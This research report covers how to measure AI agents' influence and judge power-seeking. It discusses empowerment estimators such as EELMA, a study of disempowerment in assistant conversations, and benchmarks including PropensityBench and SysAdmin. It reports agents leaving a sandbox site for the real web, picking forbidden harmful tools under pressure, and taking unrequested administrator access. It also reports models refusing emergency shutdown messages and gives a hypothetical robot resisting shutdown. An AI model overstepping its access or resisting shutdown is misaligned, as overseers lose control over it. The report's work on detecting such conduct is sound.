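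The second counterexample concerns goal revelation. A person has two buttons, one for each of her two goals, and each works 90% of the time. When a button fails, the same failure occurs whatever she wanted. An observer of the events then learns 0.9 bits about her goal, and with ζ = 1 the minimum B is 0.53 bits. If someone swaps the wires, pressing the button for her goal produces the other result 90% of the time. An observer who knows about the swap can still work out what she wanted, so goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, and her empowerment doesn't change either. But she never attains her goal, so B is 0. In the office, the equivalent is an assistant that deletes the records when the manager asks for the report, and files the report when she asks for the deletion.

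The person in this example keeps pressing the same button. A real person who noticed the swap would soon press the other one and get what she wanted again, so a swap she can detect harms her much less than in the example. The swap is still a serious problem when she makes the decision only once or can't see the result.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues tested how often the measures disagree in environments that weren't designed to separate them. They simulated 1,000 environments with 50 states each. In each state, a person had eight actions that led to five outcomes with random probabilities, and each outcome was a possible goal. Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same state as the best in 57.8% of environments. Goal revelation and B agreed in 41.8%. Two random picks from 50 states would agree only 2% of the time, so this is far more often than chance, although Ruiz-Serra and colleagues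 compare it to a coin flip. The state with the highest B was, on average, at the 96.4th percentile for goal revelation. The measures therefore agree fairly well in these environments, which had no useless switches or swapped wires.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also propose a minimum for goal revelation that can be calculated from records of a system in use, even when goals overlap. The calculation uses how often people got what they were pursuing and how many of the possible goals an average result satisfied. Suppose people got what they wanted 80% of the time and a typical result satisfied 2 of 8 goals. Chance alone would satisfy a given goal 25% of the time, so the minimum would be 0.96 bits. The evaluator still needs a record of what each person was trying to do. If people never got what they wanted, the formula would give 0.42 bits with the same chance rate, because reliable failure is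 informative too. The success and chance rates are therefore worth reporting directly, since they show whether people did better or worse than chance. The researchers advise against training a system on this figure, because that would corrupt the measurement.

### What happens in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. In their example, someone who cares about a forest asks an AI to write a public comment on plans to clear it. If the comment misstates her position, she is disempowered, even though she could have written an accurate one herself.

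The definition concerns outcomes, but a transcript rarely shows what someone's values are or what they did next. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, the chance a conversation creates for such an outcome. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls the patient's access to medicine and much of what the patient understands about the illness. This creates potential for disempowerment even if the doctor acts well. *Actualised* disempowerment means that the person adopted a false belief or acted against their values. The distinction is close to the one between capacity and realised influence, applied to the assistant's power over the user.

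A small language model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. Severe potential for distorting reality included confirming a delusion, and severe potential for distorting action meant the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life. When the potential was moderate or severe, the model also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". The larger model's ratings fell within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

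| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Actualised |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | between 0.01% and 0.1% | none found |
| Actions | between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

The researchers looked for actualised harm in conversations with moderate as well as severe potential, so some of the 0.048% may fall outside the 0.076%. Dividing the first figure by the second, which gives 63%, therefore doesn't show how often severe potential leads to harm. A proper rate would divide by all the conversations they checked, which is a larger group, and would still miss harm that left no trace.

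The actualised figures are probably lower bounds, because the method finds harm only if the user reveals it in the same conversation. Someone who sends a message the assistant wrote and later regrets it may never come back to say so. Someone who adopts a false belief may not know it is false, and most of the users with actualised reality distortion still held the belief. The first filter also dropped about one in ten of the conversations it should have kept. Mistaken flags, however, would push the figures up. At rates this low, wrongly flagging 1 conversation in 2,000 would produce the whole 0.048%.

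If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, even 0.076% of them is 76,000. The rates also vary widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user in some way, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Users often invited this by asking the chatbot to judge a partner or to write the exact words to send.

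User satisfaction wouldn't reveal the problem, because in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got more approval than average. Users may have been choosing short-term comfort over their long-term interests, or some may have wanted to defer to the assistant.

Sharma and colleagues connect their findings to gradual disempowerment. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI systems that work alone. If the people in those teams pass on judgements that aren't really theirs, and the teams win because they are faster, important work could stop reflecting human values while people still appear to be doing it.

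This kind of loss can occur without any change in a person's options. A user who sends fifty messages written by an assistant could have written every one of them, so empowerment and goal-attainment power need not fall. When the assistant cancels the office manager's access, she can no longer reach some outcomes that were open to her before, but she isn't situationally disempowered if she knows what happened and still acts on her own values. An organisation that wants to know what its people have lost therefore has to check both their options and whether their choices are their own.

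## Estimating the influence of language-model agents from their logs

The scores in the office example all relied on a complete model of the office. Nobody has such a model for an assistant that reads web pages and types commands, but its operator usually has a log of what it read and did. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) propose a method called EELMA that estimates an agent's influence from such logs without knowing its goals. They published a revised version at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

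### Why exact calculation fails on text

The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm needs the probability of each result given each action. When an agent writes text, each possible message is a separate action, and a log shows results only for the messages the agent sent.

One could skip the maximisation and estimate the mutual information by counting. The share of times that action a in state s led to state s\* estimates p(s\*|s, a), and the mutual information can be calculated from these estimates. This works in small games, where the same states recur. But web pages rarely repeat word for word, and counting treats "report filed" and "your report is now on file" as different outcomes.

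The error can go in either direction. Suppose the broken computer from the first section picks an ending at random and describes it in new words every day. No two actions are ever followed by the same result, so counting gives 2 bits to an assistant that picks evenly among four useless actions. If instead the wording of the midday screen changes every day, each screen appears once, with one action, and counting gives 0 bits even to an assistant in full control. When Song and colleagues had a language model reword the states of two games, the average estimate from counting fell from 0.134 to 0.011 bits in one and from 0.295 to 0.082 bits in the other.

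### How EELMA works

1. Collect many runs of the agent. Each run is a sequence of texts it observed and actions it took.
2. Draw examples from the runs. Each example has a state, the action the agent took there, and a state from later in the same run. The gap between the two states is random, with probability (1 − γ)γ^(k−1) for a gap of k steps. With γ at 0.9, the average gap is ten steps.
3. Turn the texts into numbers. A language model converts each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that should be similar for texts with similar meanings. A small network then compresses each embedding to 32 numbers.
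4. Train a network to recognise the later state from the current state alone. It sees 256 candidates, one real and the others from different runs, and gives each a score.
5. Train it to do the same from the current state and the action together.
6. Subtract the first score from the second, and average the differences.

Steps 4 and 5 use a training objective called InfoNCE. Let x be what the network knows, y₁ the real later state, and f(x, y) the score. With K candidates, training maximises the average of

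log [ e^f(x,y₁) / ((1/K) Σ e^f(x,yₖ)) ].

Apart from an error term discussed below, a perfectly trained network's score is the logarithm of how much more likely the later state is after x than in the log as a whole. The subtraction in step 6 removes the overall frequency p(s\*):

log [p(s\*|s,a)/p(s\*)] − log [p(s\*|s)/p(s\*)] = log [p(s\*|s,a)/p(s\*|s)].

The average of the right-hand side is the mutual information between the action and the later state, once the current state is known.

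For example, suppose an assistant has the key on half of all days and then follows one of four equally likely instructions, one of which is to delete the records. On the other days it has its ordinary account and either files or does nothing, with equal probability. The records disappear on 1 in 8 days overall and on 1 in 4 days with the key. Knowing that the assistant has the key therefore makes their disappearance twice as likely, which gives a score of 1 bit. Knowing that it also chose the delete command makes their disappearance certain, or eight times as likely as it is overall, which gives 3 bits. The delete command scores the difference, 2 bits.

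### Influence under the policy the agent follows

EELMA averages over the actions the agent took, so it estimates effective empowerment. Vivek Myers and colleagues introduced this term in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, partly because they had samples of what people and assistants did, but not of what better policies would have done. Effective empowerment measures realised influence, which can be far below an agent's capacity for influence.

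As with information flow, a Holder that always files scores 0 bits, and one that files on 97 out of 100 days scores about 0.24 bits, even though both have a capacity of 2 bits.

Scores for single actions can still be useful because they pick out consequential departures from an agent's habits, whether or not those departures do harm. Suppose the Holder files on 97 days in 100 and deletes the records on one. Filing then scores log₂(1/0.97), or 0.04 bits, and deletion scores log₂(1/0.01), or 6.6 bits, so a reviewer who sorted the log by score would see the deletion near the top. But leaving nothing filed would also score 6.6 bits because it is just as rare, and a Deleter that deletes records every day would score 0.

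This matters for measuring power-seeking, one of the original purposes of EELMA, which began at MATS, an AI safety research programme. MATS's *Scaling Empowerment Estimation of a Language Model Agent* predicts that an agent that gains elevated system privileges will show increased empowerment, because it can affect more future states. The prediction holds for the agent's capacity, but its effective empowerment rises only if it uses the privileges in more than one way.

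Giving the agent varied tasks narrows the gap. Song and colleagues drew random starting points and goals for their games, and for their web tests they added goals written by language models. An assistant with the key that obeys four equally likely instructions, one for each ending, scores the full 2 bits. But if it does nothing when told to delete records or move funds, its score falls to 0.81 bits, although it could still do both. Varied prompts can't reveal an ability that the agent declines to use or that nobody thought to request.

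The instruction also has to stay out of the state. If the estimator includes it, the state already determines an obedient assistant's action, and the assistant's score falls from 2 bits to 0. Song and colleagues' web agents received the objective in their prompt at each step, so anyone copying the method should check that the objective is not in the text used for estimation.

Leaving the instruction out creates another problem, because it guides everything the agent does later. Suppose the assistant writes the day's task in a notebook before starting. The note changes nothing, but it predicts the ending perfectly, so it scores 2 bits. Mutual information was misleading in the same way for the dead button in the first section. An operator with a safe copy of the system can test for this by replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones and seeing whether the results change.

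### Errors in the estimate

Adding the same amount to all of a network's scores for one context doesn't change how it ranks the candidates. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (Sordoni, Dziri and colleagues, 2021) shows that training therefore fixes each score only up to a term that depends on the context. The context in step 5 includes the action, so two equally influential actions can get different scores. Song and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting one score from the other only partly cancels these terms.

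An evaluator can remove most of this error by subtracting, for each context, the logarithm of the average of e^f over many random candidates. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) analyses a modified form of InfoNCE. With many candidates, this modified form approaches a family of bounds, most of which penalise scores that are too high or too low overall.

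InfoNCE estimates also can't exceed log K, where K is the number of candidates, so the limit is 8 bits with 256 candidates. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) tested the method on data with known values and found that once the estimate reached this limit, the underestimate grew in step with the true value. The web scores below are all under 1 bit, but each is the difference between two larger quantities, either of which could reach the limit. The false candidates come from other runs, so if every screen shows a session number, the network can identify the real candidate by matching the numbers. It then does almost perfectly without using the action, and training does little to teach it what the action adds.

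Song and colleagues' estimate is the difference between two InfoNCE lower bounds, so it can be too high or too low, although they describe it as a lower bound. In one of their games, EELMA's average was 0.149 bits, above the 0.134 bits from counting. Sordoni and colleagues estimate the extra information directly, without subtraction, by drawing the false candidates from states that could have followed the same starting point. This requires many examples from each starting point, or a model that can generate them.

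Some of EELMA's scores are negative, although true mutual information never is. The score for a single entry can correctly be negative. In the first round of the earlier Blahut-Arimoto example, trying to delete the records scored 0.21 bits on average, with 1 bit for each success and −0.58 bits for each failure. Failures scored below zero because trying made the records less likely to remain intact. But a negative average for a whole class of actions, over enough examples, is a sign of estimation error, as Song and colleagues acknowledge.

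The error also depends on the choice of embedding. On a reworded game, the typical error ranged from 0.034 to 0.054 bits across three language models, and the smallest model had the lowest error. With one of the three, leaving the language model unchanged gave an error of 0.107 bits, and training a small number of added parameters roughly halved it. Retraining part or all of the model made training collapse.

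Song and colleagues also asked a language model to estimate empowerment directly from a summary of the states and actions. Its estimates were 10 to 25 times too high. The comparison is a little unfair, because they asked the model for a score from 0 to 10 and defined empowerment as a maximum over policies, while the reference values were effective empowerment in bits.

### Tests in two games

Song and colleagues first tried EELMA in games small enough for counting to work. In the first, GPT-4o-mini moved around a five-by-five grid containing boxes. In the second, Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three rods without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With four disks, the puzzle has 81 possible arrangements.

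The estimates followed the counts closely in the grid, with a typical error of 0.056 bits per state. They were less accurate in the Tower of Hanoi, where the error was 0.158 bits and the average was only about 0.3. In both games, moves that changed something scored higher than moves that broke the rules and had no effect.

The results for reworded states are less consistent. An early version of the paper reported that rewording didn't harm the estimates in either game, with errors of 0.048 and 0.127 bits. An appendix to the later version reports the same finding for the grid, but its average estimate for the reworded Tower of Hanoi was 0.025 bits, when the true value was about 0.295. An evaluator shouldn't assume that an embedding will preserve the details that matter, such as which disk is on which rod.

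Song and colleagues also used the games to compare effective empowerment with capacity. As they added boxes or disks, the agents' effective empowerment fell further below the maximum, and so did their average reward. Removing the instruction to reason step by step before acting also lowered effective empowerment, from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The agents still had the same options in the game, so counting options would not have revealed the drop.

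### Websites and customer service

A proof by Myers and colleagues gives a reason to expect effective empowerment to track performance. For long horizons, the square root of effective empowerment is at most a constant times the average reward an agent earns across random goals. The proof assumes that the agent can always reach every state, which isn't true once someone has permanently deleted the records. The bound also works in only one direction, so an agent with low effective empowerment can still perform well. The Holder, for example, files its report every day with an effective empowerment of 0.

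The main practical test used WebArena, a set of working imitation websites that includes a forum modelled on Reddit, a code-hosting site, and a shop with its administration pages. The table lists each model's success rate and estimated effective empowerment.

| Site | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code hosting (GitLab) | 11.1%, 0.42 bits | 14.4%, 0.51 bits | 12.2%, 0.38 bits |
| Forum (Reddit) | 4.7%, 0.42 bits | 14.2%, 0.71 bits | 17.1%, 0.39 bits |
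| Shop administration | 9.3%, 0.36 bits | 14.8%, 0.46 bits | 17.0%, 0.36 bits |
| Shop | 15.5%, 0.50 bits | 12.8%, 0.69 bits | 15.0%, 0.55 bits |

The conference summary of *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* calls empowerment a reliable predictor of performance. On the first three sites, the correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94, but each figure comes from only three models. The reward also gives more weight to quick successes than to slow ones. On the forum, o3 completed more tasks than GPT-4o but took more steps, and its empowerment was little more than half of GPT-4o's.

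Song and colleagues later added a fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, and pooled all 16 combinations of model and site. The rank correlation with reward was 0.39. Five simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, had correlations of 0.16 or lower. But with 16 points, a correlation of 0.39 isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Song and colleagues also tested EELMA on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs for an airline and a retailer, using three sizes of Qwen2.5. The rank correlation was 0.71 over six points, which they present as descriptive only. EELMA worked for the airline but failed for the retailer, where the smaller models hardly ever succeeded but made a wide variety of invalid tool calls. If each kind of mistake produces its own error message, the action predicts what the agent sees next, so EELMA counts the mistakes as influence.

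The measure failed in a different way on the shop in WebArena, where empowerment was already fairly high and had no clear relation to reward. Song and colleagues suggest that the tasks there depended on reasoning about prices, such as finding the price range of a type of printer. An agent can be good at reaching the right pages and still give the wrong answer.

Some agents also left the imitation site. Qwen2.5-32B visited outside addresses in 43 of its 106 forum runs, more than twice the rate of any other model, and over half of these visits were to the real Reddit. Song and colleagues call this jailbreaking but attribute it to agents confusing the copy with the original. The estimator treats an outside page as another state, so leaving the site can count as influence even though it takes the agent away from its task. An operator would want to know about such visits, but a list of permitted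 addresses would find them more reliably than the estimator would.

The models in the web and customer-service tests came out in 2024 and 2025, and none completed more than about 17% of its tasks on any of the four sites. The relation between influence and performance could be quite different for newer agents that usually succeed.

### The login study

To examine gains in access more closely, Song and colleagues changed the shop's administration site so that agents were no longer logged in automatically. An agent had to find a page with the username and password, then enter them in the login form. Logging in earned no reward, but the agent couldn't do its assigned task without it.

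GPT-4o with a memory of one step logged in on 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o-mini never logged in over 182 runs, nor did GPT-4o without memory over 20 runs. The analysis therefore covers one model in one configuration.

Song and colleagues averaged the scores in two ways, over individual entries and within each run before averaging across runs. With the second method, typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits and typing invalid ones scored −0.094 bits.

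| Entry | Valid | Invalid | Difference significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Username | 0.448 bits (458 entries) | 0.170 bits (22 entries) | no, p = 0.32 |
| Password | 0.210 bits (244 entries) | −0.152 bits (265 entries) | yes, p < 0.001 |
| Both together | 0.365 bits (702 entries) | −0.127 bits (287 entries) | yes, p < 0.001 |

The difference is encouraging because EELMA had no labels showing which entries were valid or that logging in mattered. The size of the scores is less trustworthy. The true average for invalid passwords can't be below 0, so the estimate of −0.152 is off by at least 0.15 bits, more than half the score for a valid password. The significance tests also treat entries from the same run as independent, which probably makes the p-values too small.

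Song and colleagues suggest that valid and invalid usernames did not differ significantly because a username gives no access without the right password. That explanation fits poorly with valid usernames scoring more than twice as high as valid passwords. With only 22 invalid usernames, the test would have had trouble detecting a difference of this size. A username's score may also reflect what comes next, as the score of the note in the notebook did, if an agent that types the right username usually goes on to type the right password.

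The study compares valid logins with failed ones, but an operator needs to distinguish logins from everything else an agent does. On the ordinary administration site, GPT-4o averaged 0.46 bits, more than a valid login scored on the modified site. The two figures may not be on the same scale, but a threshold low enough to catch the logins could also flag a large share of routine clicks. A useful follow-up would report how many ordinary actions score at least as high as a login.

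The task required the agents to log in, and the instructions for WebArena agents give the address of the page with the credentials, so the agents weren't seeking access that nobody wanted them to have. In an appendix on power-seeking, Song and colleagues say that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is power-seeking, and they propose EELMA as a preliminary screen. Determining whether a flagged action is power-seeking requires other evidence, which the next section considers.

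### What to log and how to check the estimate

Ordinary transcripts often lack what the method needs, or mix it with text that misleads the estimator.

| What to log | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact text the agent saw before each action | This is the state from which the estimator predicts |
| The action the system carried out, separately from the agent's reasoning | An agent may describe one action and take another |
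| The task instruction, in its own field | It has to stay out of the state but be available for comparing runs |
| Whether each tool call was valid | Error messages can score as influence |
| A separate record of permissions, data and funds | The agent's screen may not show what changed |
| Session numbers and times, in their own fields | They let the network match states from one run without learning anything about influence |
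| Model version, memory settings and every failed run | Scores depend on the agent's policy, and leaving out failures changes the average |

The log of permissions is the most important addition, because it would show the Holder taking the key on the first morning even if the key barely changed its behaviour. The number of runs also matters. If an assistant has a 1% chance of deleting records each day, a log of 100 days has a 37% chance of containing no deletions.

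Before relying on an estimate, an evaluator should test the whole method on a small environment where the true values are known. The office is suitable as long as its logs look like the real ones and the evaluator uses the same embedding, number of candidates and number of runs.

| Test log for an assistant with the key at midday | True value |
|---|---|
| Always files | 0 bits |
| Files on 97 days in 100, each other ending on one | 0.24 bits |
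| Follows four equally likely instructions | 2 bits |
| Follows them, but every screen uses new wording | 2 bits |
| Follows them, but every screen shows a session number | 2 bits |
| Picks actions at random on the broken computer | 0 bits |
| Does the same, but each command has its own error message, which the evaluator doesn't count as an outcome | 0 bits |

The true values should be calculated from the rules of the environment, because counting from a log also biases the estimate upward. If an agent has four actions that don't affect which of four endings occurs, the true value is zero, but chance patterns in a 100-day log produce an estimate of about 0.07 bits on average. This is half the value Song and colleagues found for the agent in their grid.

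A small environment can't reproduce everything in a real system, so it also helps to include an action with known influence in the real logs. An operator can add a command that does nothing, have the system issue it at random moments with a random label, and keep the label out of later screens. The command's true influence is 0 bits, so its average score shows roughly how far off the estimates for real actions could be.

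## Judging whether a gain in options is power-seeking

An agent can gain access without seeking it, or seek it for ordinary reasons. In the previous section's login study, for example, agents signed in as administrators because their task required it. To conclude that an agent sought power, an investigator has to establish four things.

1. The agent's options grew, or it kept options that it would otherwise have lost.
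2. The agent's own actions brought this about.
3. The task did not require it.
4. The agent acted that way because of the options, and not by mistake, from habit or as a by-product of something else.

The measures in earlier sections help with the first point, and a record of who granted which permission usually settles the second. The third and fourth need other evidence. The power-seeking theorems don't provide it because they concern what would serve most goals, not what a particular agent was trying to achieve.

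### Access needed, held and used

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) bases its test on the principle of least privilege and flags an agent only when it takes more access than its task requires. An evaluator can apply the same idea to a deployed agent by keeping three lists.

1. **Needed.** Before reading the logs, write down the access the task requires. To check the list, run the task in a copy of the system and remove permissions one by one, leaving each one off if the task still works without it.
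2. **Held.** Take this from the system's own permission records, at the start and at the end. The difference is what the agent gained or lost, and the records should also show who granted it.
3. **Used.** List the permissions that the agent's actions relied on.

In the table, every assistant except the last has the job of filing the report.

| Assistant | Needed | Held at midday | Used in the afternoon | What the comparison shows |
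|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | ordinary account | ordinary account | filing | no excess |
| Holder | ordinary account | key it took | filing | unneeded access, taken but not used |
| Holder whose manager assigned the key | ordinary account | key it received | filing | unneeded access, but the manager's decision |
| Deleter | ordinary account | key it took | deletion | unneeded access, taken and used |
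| Assistant asked to delete a customer's record | key | key it took | deletion | no excess |

The first and last assistants did what their jobs required, although one ended up with twice as many options as the other. Most of the over-permissioned software in the first section fits the third row. In that case the office should change how it hands out keys, but the extra options are not evidence that the assistant seeks power.

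The "needed" list is the hardest to get right. Suppose the ordinary account fails to file the report on one day in ten and the key never fails. An assistant that takes the key is more reliable, but the office should decide, preferably in advance, whether that reliability justifies letting the assistant have the key. Azarm and colleagues acknowledge that their judges were as uncertain as the agents about what a task required. They also told the judges not to flag unneeded use of administrator commands where this was standard practice, so a stricter comparison would have found more excess.

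### When access is an instrumental goal

An *instrumental goal* is something an agent pursues as a means to an end. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) connects this idea to a definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were that action also guaranteed to cause the outcome.

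In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if the money were coming anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. An assistant can likewise gain access without intending to. If the office's new filing program gives administrator rights to anyone who installs it, an assistant that installs it to file the report gains those rights as a side effect.

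Another example is a robot that has to fetch coffee. It gets the beans, runs the espresso machine and resists anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee is ready. It intends the result of each step, because if that result were guaranteed, it could skip the step.

An instrumental goal can be legitimate, as getting the key is for the assistant asked to delete a customer's record. But the robot gets the beans and resists shutdown for the same reason, to make the coffee, so an investigator who asked only whether each step served the task would approve of both. The list of needed access separates the two steps, provided that it covers what the robot is allowed to do as well as what would help. Power-seeking doesn't require a hidden agenda, and Azarm and colleagues similarly say that an agent can seek power while believing that it is acting in the best interest of its goal.

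### Taking away the reason

Ward and colleagues also give a purely behavioural version of their definition. The evaluator fixes an outcome in advance, and if the agent then acts differently, that outcome was part of its reason for the original behaviour. In the office example, three such interventions distinguish between four explanations of why an assistant keeps taking the key.

| What the evaluator changes | Takes it for the task | Wants it for other uses | Wants the key itself | Habit or side effect |
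|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task no longer benefits from the key | stops | continues | continues | continues |
| The assistant already has the key | stops | stops | stops | continues |
| The key opens nothing, and the assistant knows it | stops | stops | continues | continues |

The first row is the most important, because an assistant that stops there had no use for the key beyond its job. An assistant that continues has not yet shown that it wants power, because it may be repeating a routine it learned in training regardless of whether the key is useful. Only the second and third rows can rule that out. By this report's definition, an assistant that wants the key for other uses is seeking power. One that takes the key for its task may also be seeking power, like the coffee robot, if it takes more than the task requires.

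The game CoinRun shows why habit has to be on the list. An agent runs through a level and collects a coin, which was always at the far end in training. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of the agent, it still went on to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin was not, on its own, the agent's reason for running there, though anyone who had seen only the training levels would have thought it was. An agent trained on levels with coins in many places did change course to reach them.

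Language-model agents vary from run to run, so each row needs many runs. Suppose an assistant takes the key in 18 of 20 runs when the job needs it and in 2 of 20 when the job doesn't. The job explains most of its behaviour, but the two runs where it took the key unnecessarily are worth examining. Even 0 in 20 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

An agent may also act for several reasons, each of which might not be enough alone. Ward and colleagues describe a donor who gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and pay less tax, but who would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. Removing one reason can stop the behaviour and make that reason look like the whole explanation, so the evaluator has to try removing the others as well.

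The most serious difficulty is that changing the situation can change more than one thing. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. This was more likely because the added sentence named the explosive, making the danger obvious, than because GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make it, as a naive reading of the test would suggest. Similarly, telling an assistant that it already has administrator rights could make it suspicious, and it might leave the key alone for that reason. It is safer to change the system itself and let the assistant discover the change during its ordinary work.

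Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test matches their original definition if an agent responds optimally to every change and alters its behaviour only when it gains from doing so. Language models meet these conditions only roughly, so the test's results are evidence about their reasons but not proof.

These methods could help to show whether agents in SysAdmin were resisting shutdown or just being cautious. Partway through a run, Azarm and colleagues sent an emergency message telling the agent to abandon its task, with a code that the agent had been instructed to expect. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these messages and GPT-5.2 about 40%. Claude described the message as an attempt to trick it, since it came through the user's channel and anyone who had seen the instructions could have copied the code. GPT-5.2 asked for a signed message. The researchers had no way to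 send Claude a system message mid-conversation. If an evaluator could send the order through a channel the agent had reason to trust, an agent that was merely cautious would comply. Azarm and colleagues recorded these refusals separately and left them out of their power-seeking scores.

### Capability, propensity and affordances

Evaluators of AI systems distinguish *capability*, what a system can do, from *propensity*, what it tends to do. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, add a third factor, the system's *affordances*, which are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, such as an internet connection. They also divide capability into three kinds.

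| Kind of capability | What it covers | Assistant in the morning | Worker at midday | Holder at midday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | what the system could do with any affordances at all | all four endings | all four endings | all four endings |
| Contextual | what it can do with the affordances it has now | 2 endings | 2 endings | 4 endings |
| Reachable | the same, plus what it could do with affordances it can obtain from here | 4 endings | 2 endings | 4 endings |

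Absolute capability is close to what Morriss calls ability, and contextual capability is close to what he calls ableness. What this report calls capacity corresponds to reachable capability within the horizon. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate the difference between contextual and reachable capability with a language model that can't add six-digit numbers but can find a calculator by browsing the web.

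The same model therefore has a different capacity in each system that someone builds around it. A model has the same absolute capabilities in a chat window as it does with a company's administrator tools, but testing it in the chat window is a poor guide to what it could do with those tools. Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit whenever someone proposes to change a system's affordances. Some changes matter more than others. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives the example of access to cloud accounts and their credentials, which a system could use to allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges. Such access is a gateway of the kind that empowerment measures identify, because it makes further affordances reachable.

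Propensity has to be measured differently from capability. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) compares both to the fragility of a glass, which can be measured by striking the glass with increasing force until it breaks. A capability is measured by making the task harder and recording how success changes, and a propensity by changing the incentives and recording how behaviour changes. The paper applies this approach to power-seeking and objects to the usual practice of reporting an average score on a fixed set of tests.

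Two imaginary assistants show what an average can conceal.

| How useful the key is for the task | First assistant takes it | Second assistant takes it |
|---|---|---|
| No use | 2% of runs | 24% of runs |
| Saves a little time | 10% | 24% |
| The ordinary account has stopped working | 60% | 24% |
| Average | 24% | 24% |

The first assistant takes the key mainly when it helps with the job, so an office could deal with this by keeping the ordinary account working and telling the assistant to report failures. The second takes the key whether or not it helps with the job, for some other reason or for none, so better tools won't stop it.

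Too little of a propensity can also be a fault. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) models success as most likely when a propensity is within an ideal range, neither too low nor too high. An assistant that never asked for access, for example, could not carry out the customer's deletion request. The paper also reports that propensity and capability together predicted models' behaviour better than either did alone.

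### What existing tests score

No widely used test of power-seeking counts an agent's options. Most count acts, and some count statements.

MACHIAVELLI, the 2023 set of text games mentioned earlier, scores an agent's *acts*. According to *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025), annotators labelled each scene for four kinds of power (physical energy, money, influence on well-being and social influence). An agent's score is the total over the scenes on the path it played, averaged over several games, so options it had but didn't take add nothing.

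Mujtaba and colleagues ran several agents on ten of the games and set the power score of an agent that chose at random to 100. An agent trained to win points scored 164, and one based on LLaMA 2, a small language model from 2023, scored 101. The LLaMA 2 agent won 12.8 points, barely more than the random agent's 12.0 and far fewer than the trained agent's 29.7, so its low power score could reflect either restraint or poor play.

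InstrumentalEval (2025) scores a model's *statements* in response to 76 written scenarios on topics such as avoiding shutdown, gaining privileges and copying itself. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, generated one response to each scenario and had a second model judge whether it proposed or endorsed such behaviour. For one version of Qwen3, the rate was 81.7% when the prompt included a sentence or two urging the model to preserve its ability to act, and 2.8% when a similar addition forbade deception and resistance to shutdown. Hoscilowicz rightly treats the labels as descriptions of text and does not infer intentions from them. The gap between the two rates suggests that a single rate from this test means little unless one knows what the prompt said.

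*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) scores an agent's acts by recording which simulated tools it calls. Each of its 5,874 tasks offers a safe tool and a harmful one that achieve the same result, and explicitly warns the agent against the harmful one. The benchmark then applies pressure, such as a deadline, scarce resources or the prospect of more autonomy. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool in 79.0% of cases. For o4-mini, the rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the harmful tool had an innocent name, though its description and the warnings stayed the same.

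Although the design appears to remove skill from the comparison by giving the agent two tools that would each do the job, the safe tool returns an error even when the agent calls it correctly, so only the harmful one seems to work. These rates show how readily an agent breaks a rule to finish a job, but not that it wanted the power that came with the tool.

SysAdmin comes closest to measuring a gain in options, though it too scores acts. Azarm and colleagues put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and gave each ten tasks in a row, with up to 25 turns per task. They ran this sequence ten times in each of four conditions, for 2,800 tasks in all. In one task, the agent had to create a user account that could only read certain logs. Giving itself unrestricted administrator rights at the same time would have counted as power-seeking.

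A language model read each log and flagged 51 tasks, or 1.8%. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of the flags. After this correction, the rate was 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and no more than about 1.5% for any other model. Going by those rates, Gemini accounts for over half of the confirmed cases, and Azarm and colleagues think much of its behaviour came from confusion. Gemini could see the names of later tasks and started on them without instructions. That fits the third point on the investigator's list, since no task required it, but it hardly fits the fourth.

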